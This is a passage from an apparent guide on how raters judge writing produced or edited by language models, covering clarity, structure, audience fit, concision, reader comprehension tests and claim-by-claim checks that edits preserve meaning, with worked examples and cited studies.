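| Length | Shorter than the original; target unknown | "Tighten" |
| Format | One paragraph of prose | "This paragraph" |
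| Tone | Polite and plain, as it is now | The requester asked for no change |
| Permitted changes | Copyediting, plus joining or recasting sentences to save words | "Tighten" |
| Failure | Any loss or change of a fact that the readers need, including how certain the move is | The purpose |

One model returns version A, with 47 words:

> The boiler in the community hall has stopped working, so the Tuesday art class will most likely move to the library for about three weeks. The library has no lift, so anyone who has difficulty with stairs should contact Maureen before Friday.

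Another returns version B, with 30:

> We'll hold art class at the library every Tuesday for three weeks because the hall's boiler isn't working. If you have trouble with stairs, you can tell Maureen by Friday.

Two raters compare the versions, first without the brief and then with it.

| | Without the brief | With the brief |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | B: "Shorter and much livelier." | A: "B makes the move sound certain and never mentions that there's no lift." |
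| Second rater | A: "I can't stand exclamation marks." | A: "B changes the tone, which the requester didn't ask for." |

The second rater chose A both times, but someone who doesn't mind exclamation marks can check only the later reason. The first rater may still enjoy B more. B is shorter, which counts in its favour because the request was to tighten, but it got shorter partly by dropping "most likely", "about" and the lift. It also moved Maureen's deadline, so someone could contact her on Friday and be too late.

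If the requester had written "make this punchier for the noticeboard", the tone would no longer count against B, and B would be a strong answer once its missing facts were restored. Real raters won't always change their minds this readily. The small effect in *Contextualized Evaluations* suggests that many style-based judgements would stay the same even if raters had a brief.

### Style in rater instructions

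Writing a brief for every request is a lot of work, so a large project may rely on one set of instructions for all of them. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has over 40,000 samples, scored each of two responses for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then compared them.

Several of the project's rules tie style to the task. If the user asked for a table and got a bulleted list, raters treat this as a failure to follow instructions, which is more serious than a formatting problem. They judge length by what the request calls for, so both short and long responses can be good. They mark a response down on clarity for irrelevant detail and on completeness for missing information. They can also penalise a technical answer that an average adult would struggle with if a much more accessible one was possible. The average adult is therefore the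 default reader when the request doesn't specify one.

Other rules leave room for taste. Raters should generally prefer a response whose formatting makes it more readable, provided it uses lists and tables appropriately, but they have to decide what is appropriate. They can use "slightly better" to express a personal preference. If two responses tie on everything else, raters may choose by the complexity they prefer. One passage also allows them to break a tie by length without specifying whether to prefer the shorter or longer response, but under a later one they must choose the shorter.

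When raters explain their helpfulness scores, they must avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". This keeps the explanations uniform, but it may also hide personal taste. A rater who would have written "I found this too long" may instead write "The response is too long", which makes one reader's reaction sound like a fact about the text.

Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide from a company that supplies raters to AI developers, includes a sample style guide for a general chatbot, under which responses should be polite, use humour sparingly, and address the reader as "you". The accompanying rubric counts British spelling and a missing Oxford comma as minor errors. Both could be errors under an American publisher's house style, but the sample doesn't mention a publisher and describes its readers only as a general audience.

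The examples wouldn't help a puzzled rater much. The answer meant to show how to address the reader as "you" never uses that word, and the good and bad examples of language are identical. Raters who can't work out the rule from the examples will have to go by their own taste again.

### Whose taste the instructions carry

Detailed instructions may replace the raters' taste with the taste of whoever wrote them. A rule about the Oxford comma is a small example. A more serious one comes from the OpenAI Spec, which Mercor recommends as a model for style guides. In that example, a user asks for the gist of how encrypted apps agree on a secret key. OpenAI calls one sample reply a good answer but marks it as a violation because of its "dry tone". Some users would prefer the dry version, but a rater following the Spec would have to mark it down. Mercor says that models pick up the stylistic preferences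 people introduce when ranking outputs, though it gives no data. If that is true, one author's preferences could affect everyone who uses the model.

Instructions can also make their author's taste look like agreement between raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has no option for a tie, so a rater who finds two responses equally good must choose one as slightly better, which counts as −1 for the first response or +1 for the second. The researchers average three raters' scores and round to the nearest whole number. When they train reward models, they leave out pairs that round to 0.

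Suppose three raters think two responses are tied. If each breaks the tie by personal taste, and tastes are evenly divided, they will split two to one three times out of four. The average is then a third of a point, which rounds to 0, and the pair drops out of training. If they all follow the instruction to choose the shorter response, the average is a full point, and the pair enters training as a unanimous slight preference. The instruction is defensible, since a shorter text that does the same job saves the reader time. But the raters' unanimity isn't evidence for the instruction, because they agreed by following it.

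Written rules have an advantage over a rater's private taste because other people can read them and object. To make this easier, whoever writes the rules should give a reason for each one about style, based on the tasks or their readers. If the only reason is that the company likes it, the instructions should call the rule house style. A developer may measure how well a model follows the company's house style, but shouldn't present the result as a measure of how well the model writes.

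Mercor also recommends numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version applied to each task, mainly so that nobody penalises raters for following an old rule. It suggests a shared spreadsheet for raters' questions, where they could also challenge a rule that doesn't fit their task.

A project can test a doubtful rule by having two groups of raters judge the same few hundred pairs under the full instructions, while a third group judges them without the rule. The first two groups will disagree on some verdicts by chance. If the third group disagrees with them much more often than that, the rule is affecting the results, and its author should be able to justify it based on the tasks.

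## Judging clarity, structure, audience fit and concision

Even with a task brief, a rater must judge how well the text does its job, and a single overall score hides the reasons, as Elbow complained about grades. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters used a 1-to-5 scale on several criteria to score summaries by people and by five current language models. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence.

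Raters can judge clarity, structure, audience fit and concision from the text and the brief alone, but they also need the source to judge faithfulness. *Plain language* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers much the same qualities. It defines plain language as writing in which the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. ISO prefers this test to readability formulas, which score a text by features such as word and sentence length. If a document has several groups of readers with conflicting needs, the main audience comes first.

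The scale below applies the same idea to each criterion. "Reader" always means the intended reader in the brief.

| | Poor | Adequate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The reader gets the wrong claim, or can't tell what the claim is | The reader gets the claim, but only after rereading or puzzling over a phrase | The reader gets the claim on one reading |
| Structure | The reader misses something they need, or can't see how the points connect | The reader finds and follows everything, with some searching | Everything is where the reader would look for it, and the connections are plain |
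| Audience fit | The text depends on knowledge the reader lacks, or its tone works against its purpose | A few terms, explanations or remarks are wrong for the reader, who can still use the text | The text explains what the reader doesn't know and skips what they do, in a tone that suits the purpose |
| Concision | Surplus words hide or delay what the reader needs | Some phrases could go without loss, but they cost the reader little | Any cut would remove something the reader needs |

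A rater who gives less than "good" should be able to quote the passage responsible and say how it would affect the reader. Each fault should count only once. If a text never explains "escrow", a rater could mark it down for both clarity and audience fit, making one missing definition look like two problems. Asking who would stumble helps the rater choose between them. The missing definition of "escrow" belongs under audience fit because it would stop only readers who don't know the word, whereas a label that the text invents and never defines belongs under clarity because it would stop almost anyone.

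### Clarity

A text is clear if its intended reader can understand its claim in one reading. To show that a text is unclear, a rater can point to the exact place where that reader would get stuck or misread it. In "The clinic told the pharmacy that it had the wrong address", that place is the word "it", which could mean the clinic or the pharmacy. In a report that compares "Group A" with "Group B" without saying who was in each, the reader would get stuck at the two labels.

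A buried main point is harder to quote, because every sentence around it may be clear. The rater can instead say where the main point is and who would miss it. Suppose a letter to the members of a swimming pool spends two paragraphs on the history of the building before mentioning that the pool closes on Monday. A member who stops reading after the first paragraph won't learn about the closure and may turn up on Tuesday to swim.

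Raters can easily mistake polish for clarity. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010) used a program called Coh-Metrix to measure the language of college freshmen's essays that experts had already graded. The high-scoring essays had more words before the main verb, a more varied vocabulary and rarer words, all of which tend to make a text harder to read. The high- and low-scoring essays did not differ on any of the 26 measures of features that help a reader connect one sentence with the next, such as repeated words and connectives like "because".

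Those graders may have had good reason to reward sophistication, since a student essay partly demonstrates what the student can do with language. But a rater who learned to judge writing this way could also reward sophistication in the letter about the pool, where "cessation of aquatic provision" wouldn't help readers.

Raters' comments can reveal the habit. One participant in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) favoured a passage because its wording was closer to "conventional, fluent scholarly style". That would be a good reason if the brief asked for a journal abstract, but it isn't evidence that anyone would understand the passage better.

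### Structure

Readers need to find information in a text and follow how it connects. ISO recommends putting the most important message where readers can easily find it, usually at the beginning, and what most readers need before what only some need. Instructions should follow the order of the steps, but if a mistake could cause harm, the warning should come first.

A rater can check a text against these rules and report facts about it that others can verify, such as "The deadline is in the ninth of ten paragraphs, after the parking directions." A comment like "I couldn't find the deadline" may only mean that the rater skimmed.

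Lists help when a reader will use the items one at a time, as with ingredients, steps or documents to bring to an appointment. They do damage when the items depend on each other. Take this argument for keeping a clinic open at weekends:

> Few patients come on Saturdays, but most of those who do can't come on weekdays, so closing would leave them without a doctor.

A model that likes bullets might turn it into this:

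> - Few patients come on Saturdays.
> - Most Saturday patients can't come on weekdays.
> - Closing would leave them without a doctor.

The bullets keep all three claims but leave out the words "but" and "so". Someone reading quickly could take the first bullet as a reason to close. Missing connections like these matter most to readers who know little about the subject. According to earlier research that McNamara and colleagues review, such readers can't work out the connections themselves. More knowledgeable readers usually can, and the effort sometimes helps them remember what they read.

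Raters can easily confuse structure with visible organisation. Headings and bold type make a text look orderly before anyone has read it, and some raters like that look while others find it fussy. ISO considers headings especially helpful in documents longer than a few paragraphs, so they will rarely help the reader much in an 80-word answer.

The brief can still settle some disputes over layout. Zhang and colleagues attribute one such dispute to style. The request was to describe the difference between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot. One response compared their spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in turn, while the other gave each city its own section. The first has a real advantage because the request was for the difference, and the second leaves the reader to do the comparing. If both responses had gone feature by feature, one under headings and the other in numbered points, a rater would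 have had little but taste to choose by.

### Audience fit

The same text can be good for one reader and poor for another. In one study in *Know Your Audience* (2024), people rated how easy they found summaries at three levels of complexity. Those who knew least about the topic rated the simplest summaries 1.65 higher than the most complex. The difference was 0.66 in the next group and close to zero in the two groups that knew most. The simplest summaries were also more interesting to those who knew least, but made no clear difference to the other groups' interest.

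A rater who already knows the subject will have trouble noticing when a text is too hard for its intended readers. The rater can instead use the brief to mark each term and reasoning step those readers wouldn't know, then check whether the text explains it. Explaining things they already know is also a fault, though it usually does less harm.

Simplifying a text can help some readers and hurt others. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, scientists and engineers read summaries from other fields, and in 73 of 92 judgements they favoured the simplified version for understanding. But the model had replaced some technical terms, such as "NP-hard", with less precise paraphrases. This may help a biologist who wants the gist, but a computer scientist would lose information, because "NP-hard" is a specific claim about how difficult a problem is and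 "very difficult" isn't.

Judgments about tone need the same kind of evidence as judgments about vocabulary. A joke in a letter about unpaid rent might lead the tenant to think the matter isn't urgent, which would defeat the letter's purpose. A rater who writes only "too chummy" has recorded a dislike without identifying any effect on the reader.

The personal taste that raters most easily mistake for audience fit is a preference for text written at their own level. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts that a language model had edited or generated. One participant complained that the model's text had "too many specific terms". That complaint is useful evidence about audience fit only if the participant resembles the intended reader.

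### Concision

Concision is different from shortness. A long contract can be concise if the parties need every clause, and a three-line email can be padded. A rater who likes short texts will reward an answer that omits half of what the reader needed, and one who likes thorough texts will reward repetition. Length was also what raters disagreed about most often in the data from Zhang and colleagues, so a project has good reason to ask raters for a more specific criticism than "too long".

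A rater can test concision by deleting a phrase and asking whether the intended reader loses anything they need. If so, the rater restores the phrase; otherwise, the rater leaves it out and tries another.

Suppose someone leaves this 60-word note in the kitchen of a community bakery for whoever has the evening shift:

> The dough must prove (rise before baking) until it has doubled in size. This kitchen is cold and yeast works slowly at low temperatures, so it's best to allow three hours instead of the usual one. The dough is ready to bake when a dent from a gentle press with one finger fills back in slowly.

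The purpose is to get tonight's bread baked properly. The table shows the test for two possible readers: an experienced baker who has never worked in this kitchen and a volunteer who has never made bread.

| Words cut | What the experienced baker loses | Words left | What the volunteer loses | Words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is worth noting that" (5) | Nothing | 55 | Nothing | 55 |
| "in size" and "back in" (4) | Nothing | 51 | Nothing | 51 |
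| "because yeast works slowly at low temperatures" (7) | Nothing, since any baker knows this | 44 | An explanation, but nothing they need tonight | 44 |
| "instead of the usual one" (5) | The sign that "three hours" isn't a slip, so it goes back | 44 | Nothing, since they have no usual time in mind | 39 |
| "(rise before baking)" (3) | Nothing | 41 | The meaning of "prove", so it goes back | 39 |
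| The last two sentences (20) | Nothing, since they know the finger test | 21 | A way to tell when to start baking, so they go back | 39 |
| What remains of the second sentence (13 or 8) | The one fact they couldn't have known, so it goes back | 21 | How long to wait, so it goes back | 39 |

The baker's version has 21 words:

> The dough must prove until it has doubled. This kitchen is cold, so allow three hours instead of the usual one.

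The volunteer's has 39:

> The dough must prove (rise before baking) until it has doubled. This kitchen is cold, so allow three hours. To check that the dough is ready, press it gently with one finger. If the dent fills slowly, start baking.

Both versions of the note are concise. The volunteer's is nearly twice as long as the baker's, but the baker's still includes a phrase that the volunteer doesn't need. Purpose matters too, because a note written for a baking course would have to keep the explanation about yeast.

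Explaining too little can do more harm than explaining too much. A volunteer who gets the version written for a baker may ruin the bread, whereas a baker loses only a few seconds reading the volunteer's version. When the brief marks the reader's knowledge as unknown, a rater should therefore hesitate to call an explanation unnecessary.

The rater has to leave each cut in place while testing the next. "Until it has doubled" and the finger test both tell the volunteer when the dough is ready, so the volunteer needs only one of them. A rater who tested each phrase separately, with the rest of the note intact, would wrongly conclude that both could go. Deleting phrases also can't reveal what the writer left out, such as an oven temperature the volunteer needs, so the rater has to compare the text with the brief as well.

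### Scientific text revised by a language model

When raters say one text is clearer than another, they often mean that it felt easier to read. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked about this feeling. They took paragraphs from 2022 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, and had GPT-3.5 improve them. The ten prompts came from a survey of what colleagues and students use on their own writing, ranging from "Please polish the following text" to requests for better coherence.

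Twenty NLP researchers then compared originals with revisions. Each judged 20 pairs, with two researchers per pair, for a total of 200 pairs. For each of eight statements, two on each of four dimensions, they marked which version fitted better and whether strongly or slightly. Miletić and Falk put the answers on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers indicate a preference for the revision.

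| Dimension | One of its two statements | Mean | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | "I was able to understand the paragraph without difficulty." | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| Excitement | "I found the text enjoyable to read." | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Authenticity | "The authors are genuinely engaged with the topic they studied." | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | "The authors appeared competent and trustworthy." | −0.08 | −0.10 |

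Cohen's *d*, the mean divided by the standard deviation, measures the size of the preference relative to the spread of the answers. It is moderate for clarity. If every answer had been a slight preference, a mean of −0.44 would correspond to 72% of answers favoring the revision and 28% the original. The result for trustworthiness could easily be chance (p = 0.054), and its other statement, "I remained critical of the authors' arguments while reading", could describe a reader who distrusts the authors or one who is reading carefully.

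These raters belonged to the real audience for the papers, unlike those in most rating projects. But the pairs weren't typical, because Miletić and Falk ranked the revisions by how far they differed from the originals and chose the 200 pairs from the top 300. A lighter edit would probably have made less difference, and current models may revise differently from GPT-3.5.

Nobody tested whether the researchers understood the revised paragraphs better. The revisions tended to use longer words that people learn later in life, and such words generally make a text harder. Still, some of the preference for the revisions was probably deserved. The clumsier passage in the study's sample pair describes research that "keeps on increasing significantly", and a reader might well get through a version without such phrases faster. But faster reading isn't the same as better understanding, and which of them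 the revisions achieved can't be determined from the ratings.

Miletić and Falk also interviewed five of the raters, who generally had negative views of AI writing even though the ratings favoured the revisions. Most of the five had guessed, without much confidence, which text in a pair came from the model. They relied on different clues, such as repetitive vocabulary, even sentence lengths, punctuation and the number of references. They may often have guessed wrong and favoured the writing they claimed to dislike, or they may have recognised it, disliked it in principle and still found it easier to read.

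Another possible explanation is that the raters with negative attitudes preferred the originals. The positive ratings come from all 20 raters but the negative attitudes come from only five, and the study doesn't report how those five voted. Individual raters differed, especially on authenticity and trustworthiness, where some clearly favoured the human text and others strongly favoured the revision. To find out whether attitudes affect choices, a project would have to record every rater's attitude before they start and compare it with their ratings.

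*LLM or Human?* gives some reason to doubt that knowing about AI involvement always counts against a text. Participants preferred model-edited abstracts (45%) to those written entirely by people or entirely by a model (27–28% each). Most of this preference came from the "info" condition, part of the study's work on how knowledge of authorship affects judgement, where 55% chose the edited version. Some participants liked the idea of combining human substance with a model's clarity, but that is also an attitude to AI writing and could sway ratings as easily as hostility could.

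### Testing texts on readers

Ratings of clarity are predictions about a reader, and a project can test some of them with actual readers. Schriver (1989), in *Evaluating text quality*, sorted methods for judging texts into three classes. Text-focused methods, such as readability formulas, use only the text. Expert-judgement-focused methods rely on the opinion of someone who knows about writing or the subject. Reader-focused methods examine what the intended readers do with the text. Rating a model's output fits best in the expert-judgement class, even when the rater has little expertise.

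Schriver contrasts reading to understand a text with reading to evaluate and revise it, and stresses that even experienced writers often need help to spot what is wrong. *Determining the skopos adequacy of non-instructive texts* quotes her as saying that expert judgement "should not be used in isolation" but combined with other methods, particularly reader-focused ones. ISO likewise says that following its guidelines makes it likely that people can use a document, but that only evaluation can make sure they can.

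The most common test is a set of comprehension questions. The question writer should work from the brief and the facts the text has to convey, before seeing the versions being compared, because questions based on one version will favour it. Each reader should be randomly assigned only one version, since anyone who has read another already knows some of the answers.

It also helps to ask some of the questions before anyone reads. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, the share of people who got one true-or-false question right rose from 59% to 78% after reading simplified health texts, and from 33% to 52% after reading the originals. Both groups improved by 19 points, so the higher final score for the simplified texts is not evidence that they taught readers more.

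A better test of structure is to have people find a fact in the text. The researcher gives them a question such as "Who should you contact if you can't manage stairs?" and records whether they find the answer and how long it takes. A text that people understand well when they read every word can still do badly on this test if the answer is in the wrong place.

The best test of instructions is to have someone follow them. The bakery could give the 39-word note to a volunteer and check what they bake. When this is impractical or unsafe, researchers can ask people what they intend to do. *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* compared three versions of official advice on staying at home with COVID-19. Participants answered six questions about the content and then chose what they would do if they had symptoms. Only "definitely stay at home for 7 days" counted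 as a success, so "I would try" was a failure. Intentions are weaker evidence than actions, but they can show when people understand a text but don't plan to follow it.

### When liking and understanding come apart

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and comprehension scores from the same readers. They took 50 medical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had a language model write six more summaries of each. Four prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), a fifth asked for all four, and a sixth asked for nothing in particular. The readers were 150 people without medical training from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions, which were the same for every summary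 of a given abstract.

Raters scored the human and model summaries about the same. None of the six kinds of model summary scored significantly higher than the human summaries on anything, and only one scored significantly lower, on whether it gave enough background. But readers of the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly, even though standard readability formulas gave the model's summaries better scores. The human summaries were also the shortest, which suggests that the extra words in the others didn't help much.

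Readers may have preferred one kind of summary even though the ratings showed no difference. Some crowdworkers probably gave ratings without reading, and random ratings make any two texts look alike. Random answers would also blur a difference in comprehension, but the multiple-choice questions still showed one. Recall, another measure of understanding, did not differ significantly, so the case against the model's summaries rests on those questions.

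Guo and colleagues analysed a stricter subset of 459 responses, excluding people who failed an attention question or finished unusually fast or slowly. In this subset, people who rated a summary higher tended to understand it slightly better. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a rise of only 0.037 to 0.048 in the normalised comprehension score, depending on the criterion. The rise was largest for faithfulness and smallest for simplicity, but the five criteria were too close together for their order to mean much.

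*Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews*, a randomised trial with 238 participants, found a similar but smaller gap. It tested two formats for telling the public about medical evidence. Preference was nearly identical, at 12.25 and 12.32 on a scale from 2 to 20, but readers of the blogshots, a brief format made for sharing online, answered an average of 7.01 out of 8 questions correctly, compared with 6.46 for readers of the standard summaries. With a p-value of 0.043, this result is weak evidence on its own.

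In other studies, liking and comprehension rose together. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a Google study, randomly assigned people to read either original or simplified texts. Those who read the simplified texts scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and rated the reading 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The improvement in accuracy was about the same whether or not they could look back at the text. Ratings of ease can therefore match comprehension, but researchers who collect only those ratings can't tell when they do.

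Comprehension questions also make careless answers easier to detect. Someone who picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so a score near 25% suggests guessing, whereas a random rating of 4 out of 5 looks like any other 4. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) gives this as one possible reason why ratings were less reliable than questions for its target readers, some of whom had lost motivation and stopped reading. Their loss of motivation is also a reason to consider whether readers like a text, since they learn nothing from one they abandon, even if they would have understood it.

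### Using reader tests to check raters

Reader tests are too expensive to run on every pair of outputs. If about two thirds of answers are correct, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as Google's 3.9 points requires around 2,300 independent answers for each version. Several answers from one person aren't independent, so in practice the number would be higher. But a project can pool answers across many pairs of texts, because the aim is to check the raters and not any single pair.

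For example, the project could take 100 pairs in which raters clearly preferred one text for clarity and give both versions to people who match the brief. If readers of the preferred texts don't understand more or find facts faster, what the raters call clarity may be mostly polish. The project could then review the raters' reasons, rewrite the guideline and test again. Pooling the results hides differences between kinds of text. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, simplified reports raised the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 82.2% overall, but for pathology reports the share rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%, which wasn't significant.

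Such tests can't settle every judgement. Comprehension questions can't show whether a condolence letter is warm enough, and a difference in concision may save each reader only a few seconds. In these cases, a rater's reasons are still the main evidence.

Whoever scores the answers should check them against the facts, not against the version each person read. Readers who understood the livelier notice about the art class perfectly would name Friday as the last day to contact Maureen, which is wrong.

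## Judging whether meaning was preserved

An edited text can be clear, well organised and concise and still misstate what its author meant. Meaning preservation is the degree to which an edited text makes the same claims as the original, with the same strength and stance. To judge it, a rater needs both texts and a way to compare them that doesn't depend on which reads better.

### Comparing claim by claim

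The rater first lists the claims in the original, ideally before reading the edit. A claim is anything a reader could accept or dispute on its own, together with any hedge or source attached to it. "Sales rose in May because of the heatwave" contains two claims, that sales rose in May and that the heatwave caused the rise. The rater then looks for each claim in the edited text and marks it as kept, changed or dropped. Finally, the rater lists every claim in the edited text that has no match in the original.

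| Mark | Original | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "The shop shuts at five in the afternoon." | "The shop closes at 5 p.m." |
| Lost | "Entry is free, but you have to book." | "Entry is free." |
| Added | "The bridge is closed." | "The bridge is closed for repairs." |
| Strengthened | "The tablets may cause drowsiness." | "The tablets cause drowsiness." |
| Weakened | "You must wear a helmet." | "You should wear a helmet." |
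| Reversed | "The plan saves less than it costs." | "The plan costs less than it saves." |

Raters have to compare the two texts in both directions. A rater who lists the original's claims and looks for each one in the edited text will find whatever the edit lost or altered, but may miss claims it added. For example, the edit could keep all ten of the author's claims and add an eleventh that is false. Checking only the edited text's claims against the original can miss omissions instead.

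An edit can keep every claim and still change the meaning by shifting the emphasis, so the rater also compares the texts as wholes. Suppose an author lists three doubts about a plan and ends by supporting it. If the edit moves the doubts to the end, the author may seem to oppose the plan. Hedges and attributions deserve a separate check because they are short and deleting them usually makes a sentence smoother. If an edit shortens "The seller says the roof is sound" to "The roof is sound", the author is now vouching for the roof.

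Voice is harder for a rater to judge. Taking "I reckon" out of a letter might barely affect its claims, yet the requester may no longer recognise the letter as their own, and the rater can't easily tell how much they would mind. Measuring style doesn't settle this either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like them. The edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own on a statistical measure of style, but the participants considered them as representative of their style as texts they had written unaided. People may be less forgiving when a model edits their words, so if voice matters, the project should ask the requester to judge it.

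### A fluent edit that changes the conclusion

Suppose a volunteer asks a model to "tidy up the English" in this note to the town council:

> In the six weeks we had the new bins, there was about a fifth less litter in the park, which may be partly because it rained a lot. Two of the wardens told us that the bins are hard to empty. So we think the trial is worth repeating in summer, before the council buys any more bins.

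The model returns:

> The new bins cut litter in the park by a fifth in just six weeks. Although they can be hard to empty, they have proved their worth. The council should buy more and repeat the trial in summer.

A rater who sees only the edit has good reason to score it highly. It has 38 words to the original's 63, a councillor would understand it on one reading, and it ends with a firm recommendation. But the rater can't tell from the edit that it rained. The edit is clearer and more concise partly because it leaves out the qualifications that made the original slower to read, and a rater who compared the two texts for meaning would judge it differently.

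| Claim in the original | In the edit | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted six weeks | "in just six weeks" | Kept |
| There was about a fifth less litter | "by a fifth" | Slightly strengthened |
| Rain may explain part of the difference | Missing | Lost |
| Two wardens said the bins are hard to empty | "they can be hard to empty" | Weakened, and the attribution is lost |
| The trial may be worth repeating in summer | "should … repeat the trial in summer" | Strengthened |
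| The council should wait for that before buying more | "should buy more" | Reversed |

Checking the edit's claims against the original also turns up two that the volunteer never made: that the bins caused the drop in litter, as "cut" implies, and that they had proved their worth. The council would therefore receive a recommendation to buy, although the volunteer wanted it to wait.

A faithful edit is possible, but it is less striking:

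> Litter in the park fell by about a fifth in the six weeks we had the new bins, though this may be partly because it rained a lot. Two wardens told us the bins are hard to empty. We think the trial is worth repeating in summer, before the council buys more bins.

It has 56 words. A rater who compared the two edits without the original would probably prefer the shorter one.

### Sorting the changes

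In *Analyzing Revision*, Faigley and Witte (1981) divided the changes writers make into surface changes and changes of meaning. Surface changes neither add nor remove information. They include corrections to spelling and punctuation, and rewording that preserves the meaning. Faigley and Witte called a change of meaning a macrostructure change if it would alter a summary of the text, and a microstructure change if it affects only a detail.

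The summary test helps a rater decide how serious a change is. Dropping "about" from the note on the bins is a microstructure change, because a one-sentence summary would stay the same. Dropping the advice to wait is a macrostructure change, because the summary would change from "test the bins again first" to "buy more bins".

Faigley and Witte's scheme counts changes of modality, such as "may" to "will", as formal surface changes, alongside changes of tense and number. This doesn't suit the rating of edits, because changing that one word can turn a possible side effect into a certain one. A rater should mark the claim as strengthened. Faigley and Witte also studied people revising their own work, who are free to change its meaning in a way that a model editing someone else's text is not.

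In other schemes, annotators mark the words that changed. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such scheme, SALSA, for judging simplified texts. Annotators mark the affected spans in the original and simplified sentences, label each edit as an insertion, deletion, substitution, reordering, split or change of structure, and judge whether it helped or harmed the text and by how much. A deletion may be a useful generalisation or may remove something important, so annotators have to consider its effect as well as its type.

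Marked spans make a judgement easy to check because they show which words the annotator meant. But they can hide the combined effect of several edits. In the last sentence of the note, the model moved the purchase ahead of the trial and replaced "before" with "and". An annotator could mark these as a reordering and a substitution, which are often harmless, and miss that together they reversed the advice. A project can use spans to locate the changes and the list of claims to judge whether they changed the meaning.

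The number of changes also affects how hard an edit is to check. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observe that language models often make many scattered edits that depend on each other and notably alter the meaning. Human editors tend to group dependent changes into one self-contained edit that preserves the meaning. Ziegenbein and colleagues therefore trained a model to suggest edits that the author can accept or reject one at a time. Such edits also suit raters, who can compare each one with the sentence it replaces.

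### Student essays revised by people and models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models change meaning even during light edits. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a version of Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction labelled general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments.

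When the models were asked for minimal edits, their versions had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the first drafts. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter the meaning of human writing, even when asked for minimal edits.

These percentages alone can't show whether meaning was preserved, because they count kinds of words, not claims. Replacing "they" with "the cars" removes a pronoun without changing the meaning, and deleting "not" reverses a claim without changing either count.

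A bigger problem is that the prompt printed for minimal edits asks for a rewrite. In the main text, Abdulhai and colleagues describe minimal edits as making "only necessary corrections", but the prompt in their appendix reads, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." The models' word choices suggest that they did rewrite the essays. Abdulhai and colleagues measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and rises as their word use differs. With the expert's comments, the three models averaged between 0.570 and 0.616 under the "minimal" instruction, while Claude Haiku averaged only 0.476 when asked for a general revision. If the printed prompt is the one they used, the 40–87% and 31–56% figures describe rewriting at constant length and are poor evidence about minimal edits.

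The expert's comments also complicate the results, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model told to correct the grammar and also shown advice to strengthen the argument receives conflicting requests. The appendix includes results without the comments, based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The shift is the distance between an essay's embeddings before and after revision.

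| Instruction | Model | Shift with comments | Shift without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Grammar | gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| "Minimal" | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| "Minimal" | gpt-5-mini | 0.294 | 0.240 |

The shifts in the grammar and "minimal" rows were measured with different embedding programs, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Within the grammar rows, adding the comments roughly tripled the shift, which suggests that much of the change came from the models following the expert's advice. The shift under the "minimal" instruction was large with or without the comments, as expected if the models were told to rewrite. On the same program, grammar edits by these two models produced shifts of only 0.039 and 0.051.

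The size of a shift doesn't prove whether the meaning changed, however. One essay in the appendix shows how differently a comparison of claims can turn out. In it, a student describes friends who were injured in a car crash, then weighs the case for self-driving cars.

| | First draft | Student's revision | gpt-5-mini, "minimal" | gpt-5-mini, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's position | Is wary and wouldn't buy one | Adds that society shouldn't popularise them | Is wary and wouldn't buy one | Is wary and wouldn't buy one |
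| Help for disabled people | "One point" in favour | A point in favour | One of several "strong arguments" | "One strong argument" |
| Electric power | The cars would be electric | The cars would be electric | The cars would probably speed up the switch to electric power | The cars would help the environment if they were electric |
| Main additions | – | Lost jobs, failing insurers, less mindful travel | The crash "has haunted me" | A closing sentence weighing benefits against risks |

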